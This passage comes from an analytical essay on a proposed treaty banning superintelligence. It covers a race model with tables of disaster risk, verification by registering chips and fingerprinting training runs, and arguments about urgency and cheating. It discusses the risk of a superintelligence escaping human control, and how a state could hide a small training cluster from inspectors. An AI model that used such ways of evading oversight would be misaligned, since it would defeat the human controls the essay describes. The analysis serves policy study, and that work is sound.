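Teams behave differently if they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose two teams have capabilities somewhere between 0 and 4. A team that reduces its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning only from 50 per cent to about 52.5 per cent. It also adds a 10 per cent chance of disaster if it wins, so reducing safety is not worthwhile. With *n* teams and capabilities between 0 and *μ*, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*), again up to 1. A team that knows only its own capability, *c*, chooses *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1).

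These formulas give the following average chances of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 4.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 8% | 5% | 33% |
| Every team's capability | 23% | 12% | 45% |

In these examples, more rivals, more hostility and more information all increase the danger, though the effect of information depends partly on the numbers used. For instance, if capabilities range only from 0 to 1, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 are in more danger when each knows only its own capability than when they know everything.

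The model leaves out much of what governments can do. Its teams cannot bargain, punish cheating or stop, and precautions only slow them down. It therefore does not show that inspections are dangerous, since inspectors who enforce a limit also change what a team gains by rushing. It does suggest that the US–China dialogue should share ways to test AI systems without revealing how far each side has got. Incident warnings may reveal some of that anyway, because a report of what an AI system did is also evidence of its capabilities.

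### How well does the comparison with weapons hold?

Governments that banned biological weapons already agreed that anthrax kills people, but there is much less agreement about the dangers of superintelligence, even among those building AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people, according to VOA. Trump sees a technology with "some bad elements". The 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction does not help much, because a superintelligence need not be a weapon.

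A ban also needs a threshold. The laser protocol defines blindness by a score on an eye chart, but nobody can establish that an AI outperforms humans at nearly everything until someone has built it. The draft treaty therefore limits the number of operations used to train a model. That number is precise, but it doesn't measure the model's ability. If better methods cut the computing a model needs by two-thirds every year, developers could fit a model of GPT-4's ability under the limit within three years. The draft's ban on research is meant to prevent this, but researchers can think of better methods without a data centre, and inspectors would struggle to detect that work.

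Civilian value is a greater obstacle to a ban on superintelligence than it was for lasers, because the ban would prohibit the product that companies hope to sell, along with any medicine or science it might produce. Supporters can reply that narrower AI would remain legal and could provide many of the same benefits. This reply depends on narrow systems being nearly as useful, but developers are investing in general ones because they expect them to be more useful.

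A ban that allows development, like the laser protocol, would not work if the main danger is losing control of a superintelligence, because the disaster could happen during a test, before anyone decided to use it. States would have to ban development, as they did in the Biological Weapons Convention. That treaty distinguishes vaccines from weapons by their purpose, but a superintelligence built to cure cancer might be just as hard to control as one built for war.

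### Counting chips

The main advantage of a ban on superintelligence over one on autonomous weapons is that it would be easier to verify. Unlike the software that makes a drone autonomous, an advanced model takes large numbers of specialised chips to train, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Inspectors could record each chip when it leaves the factory and later check that it is where its owner says it is. They could also look for undeclared data centres, which use a lot of electricity and give off heat.

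Inspectors would then need to know what the declared chips were doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a coded fingerprint of the model they were training. The owner would later describe the training, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. They could check a random sample of the chips. If 1 per cent of the chips in a large data centre were doing forbidden work, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time.

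How well this works against secret data centres depends on the size of the violation. The table shows what completing a training run in 90 days would require, assuming that an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Size of the training run | H100 chips needed | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's limit | About 320 | 0.45 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ operations | About 320,000 | 450 megawatts |

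A government could hardly hide the larger project, which would use as much electricity as a city, but it could put 320 chips in an ordinary office building. The registration rule partly solves this problem, since a cluster of 16 chips would take about five years to reach the limit. It would not catch a state that had kept a few hundred unregistered chips from before the treaty. Hardware monitoring could therefore stop an open race to build ever larger models, but would be much less reliable once a small cluster was enough to build something dangerous.

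American export controls give Washington practice in tracking chips, but they also encourage China to make its own. Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was developing domestic ones, though he thought it was probably many years behind. A treaty would also have to cover Chinese chip factories, whose owners would have to let inspectors in.

### Is there time for gradual law?

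The best argument for acting early is that the usual arms control process may be too slow. States have discussed autonomous weapons in the CCW for thirteen years without starting to negotiate a treaty. They often learn from failure, as they did with poison gas, but if a superintelligence escaped human control, they might not get a second attempt. Representative Yassamin Ansari urged early action in November 2026, writing that Congress must pause advanced AI development, ban superintelligence and not wait until 2027.

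A race also worsens Collingridge's dilemma about acting too early or too late. By the time the danger is obvious to everyone, the leader may be months from its goal and see little reason to stop.

However, urgency alone does not show that a ban would work, and the forecast that makes a ban seem urgent may be wrong. Governments worried in the 1970s about new weapons of mass destruction that never appeared. A mistaken ban on superintelligence would do far more harm than a mistaken ban on those weapons, because people would lose whatever benefits superintelligence might have brought.

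Suppose a superintelligence would prevent a million deaths a year. A ten-year ban would then lead to ten million preventable deaths, equal to one-eighth of 1 per cent of the world's population. Judged by the number of deaths alone, the ban would still be worth it if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than one-eighth of a percentage point. A ban could therefore be justified even if the estimated benefits of superintelligence were large, provided the danger is real. But the calculation assumes that the ban reduces the danger, which opponents doubt.

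They worry most that a ban would stop careful developers but not those who cheat, as the Soviet Union did on biological weapons. The reward for secretly building the first superintelligence might be much greater, and in the two-state game a larger reward for cheating required a higher chance of detection. Bessent takes a similar view of the present competition. He said that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using in cyberattacks.

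The enforcement powers in the draft treaty are meant to solve this problem, but using them might start the kind of war that arms control is supposed to prevent, for example if the United States bombed a Chinese data centre because it suspected a secret training run. Inspectors would also have to be right about what was inside the data centre.

Supporters can answer that a ban needs fewer participants than most arms treaties, because the United States and China dominate advanced AI. The two also do not have to trust each other much. If each government believed that it would lose control of any superintelligence it built, it would gain little by winning the race and would have a reason to hold back. Neither has yet shown that it believes this strongly enough to limit its own laboratories.
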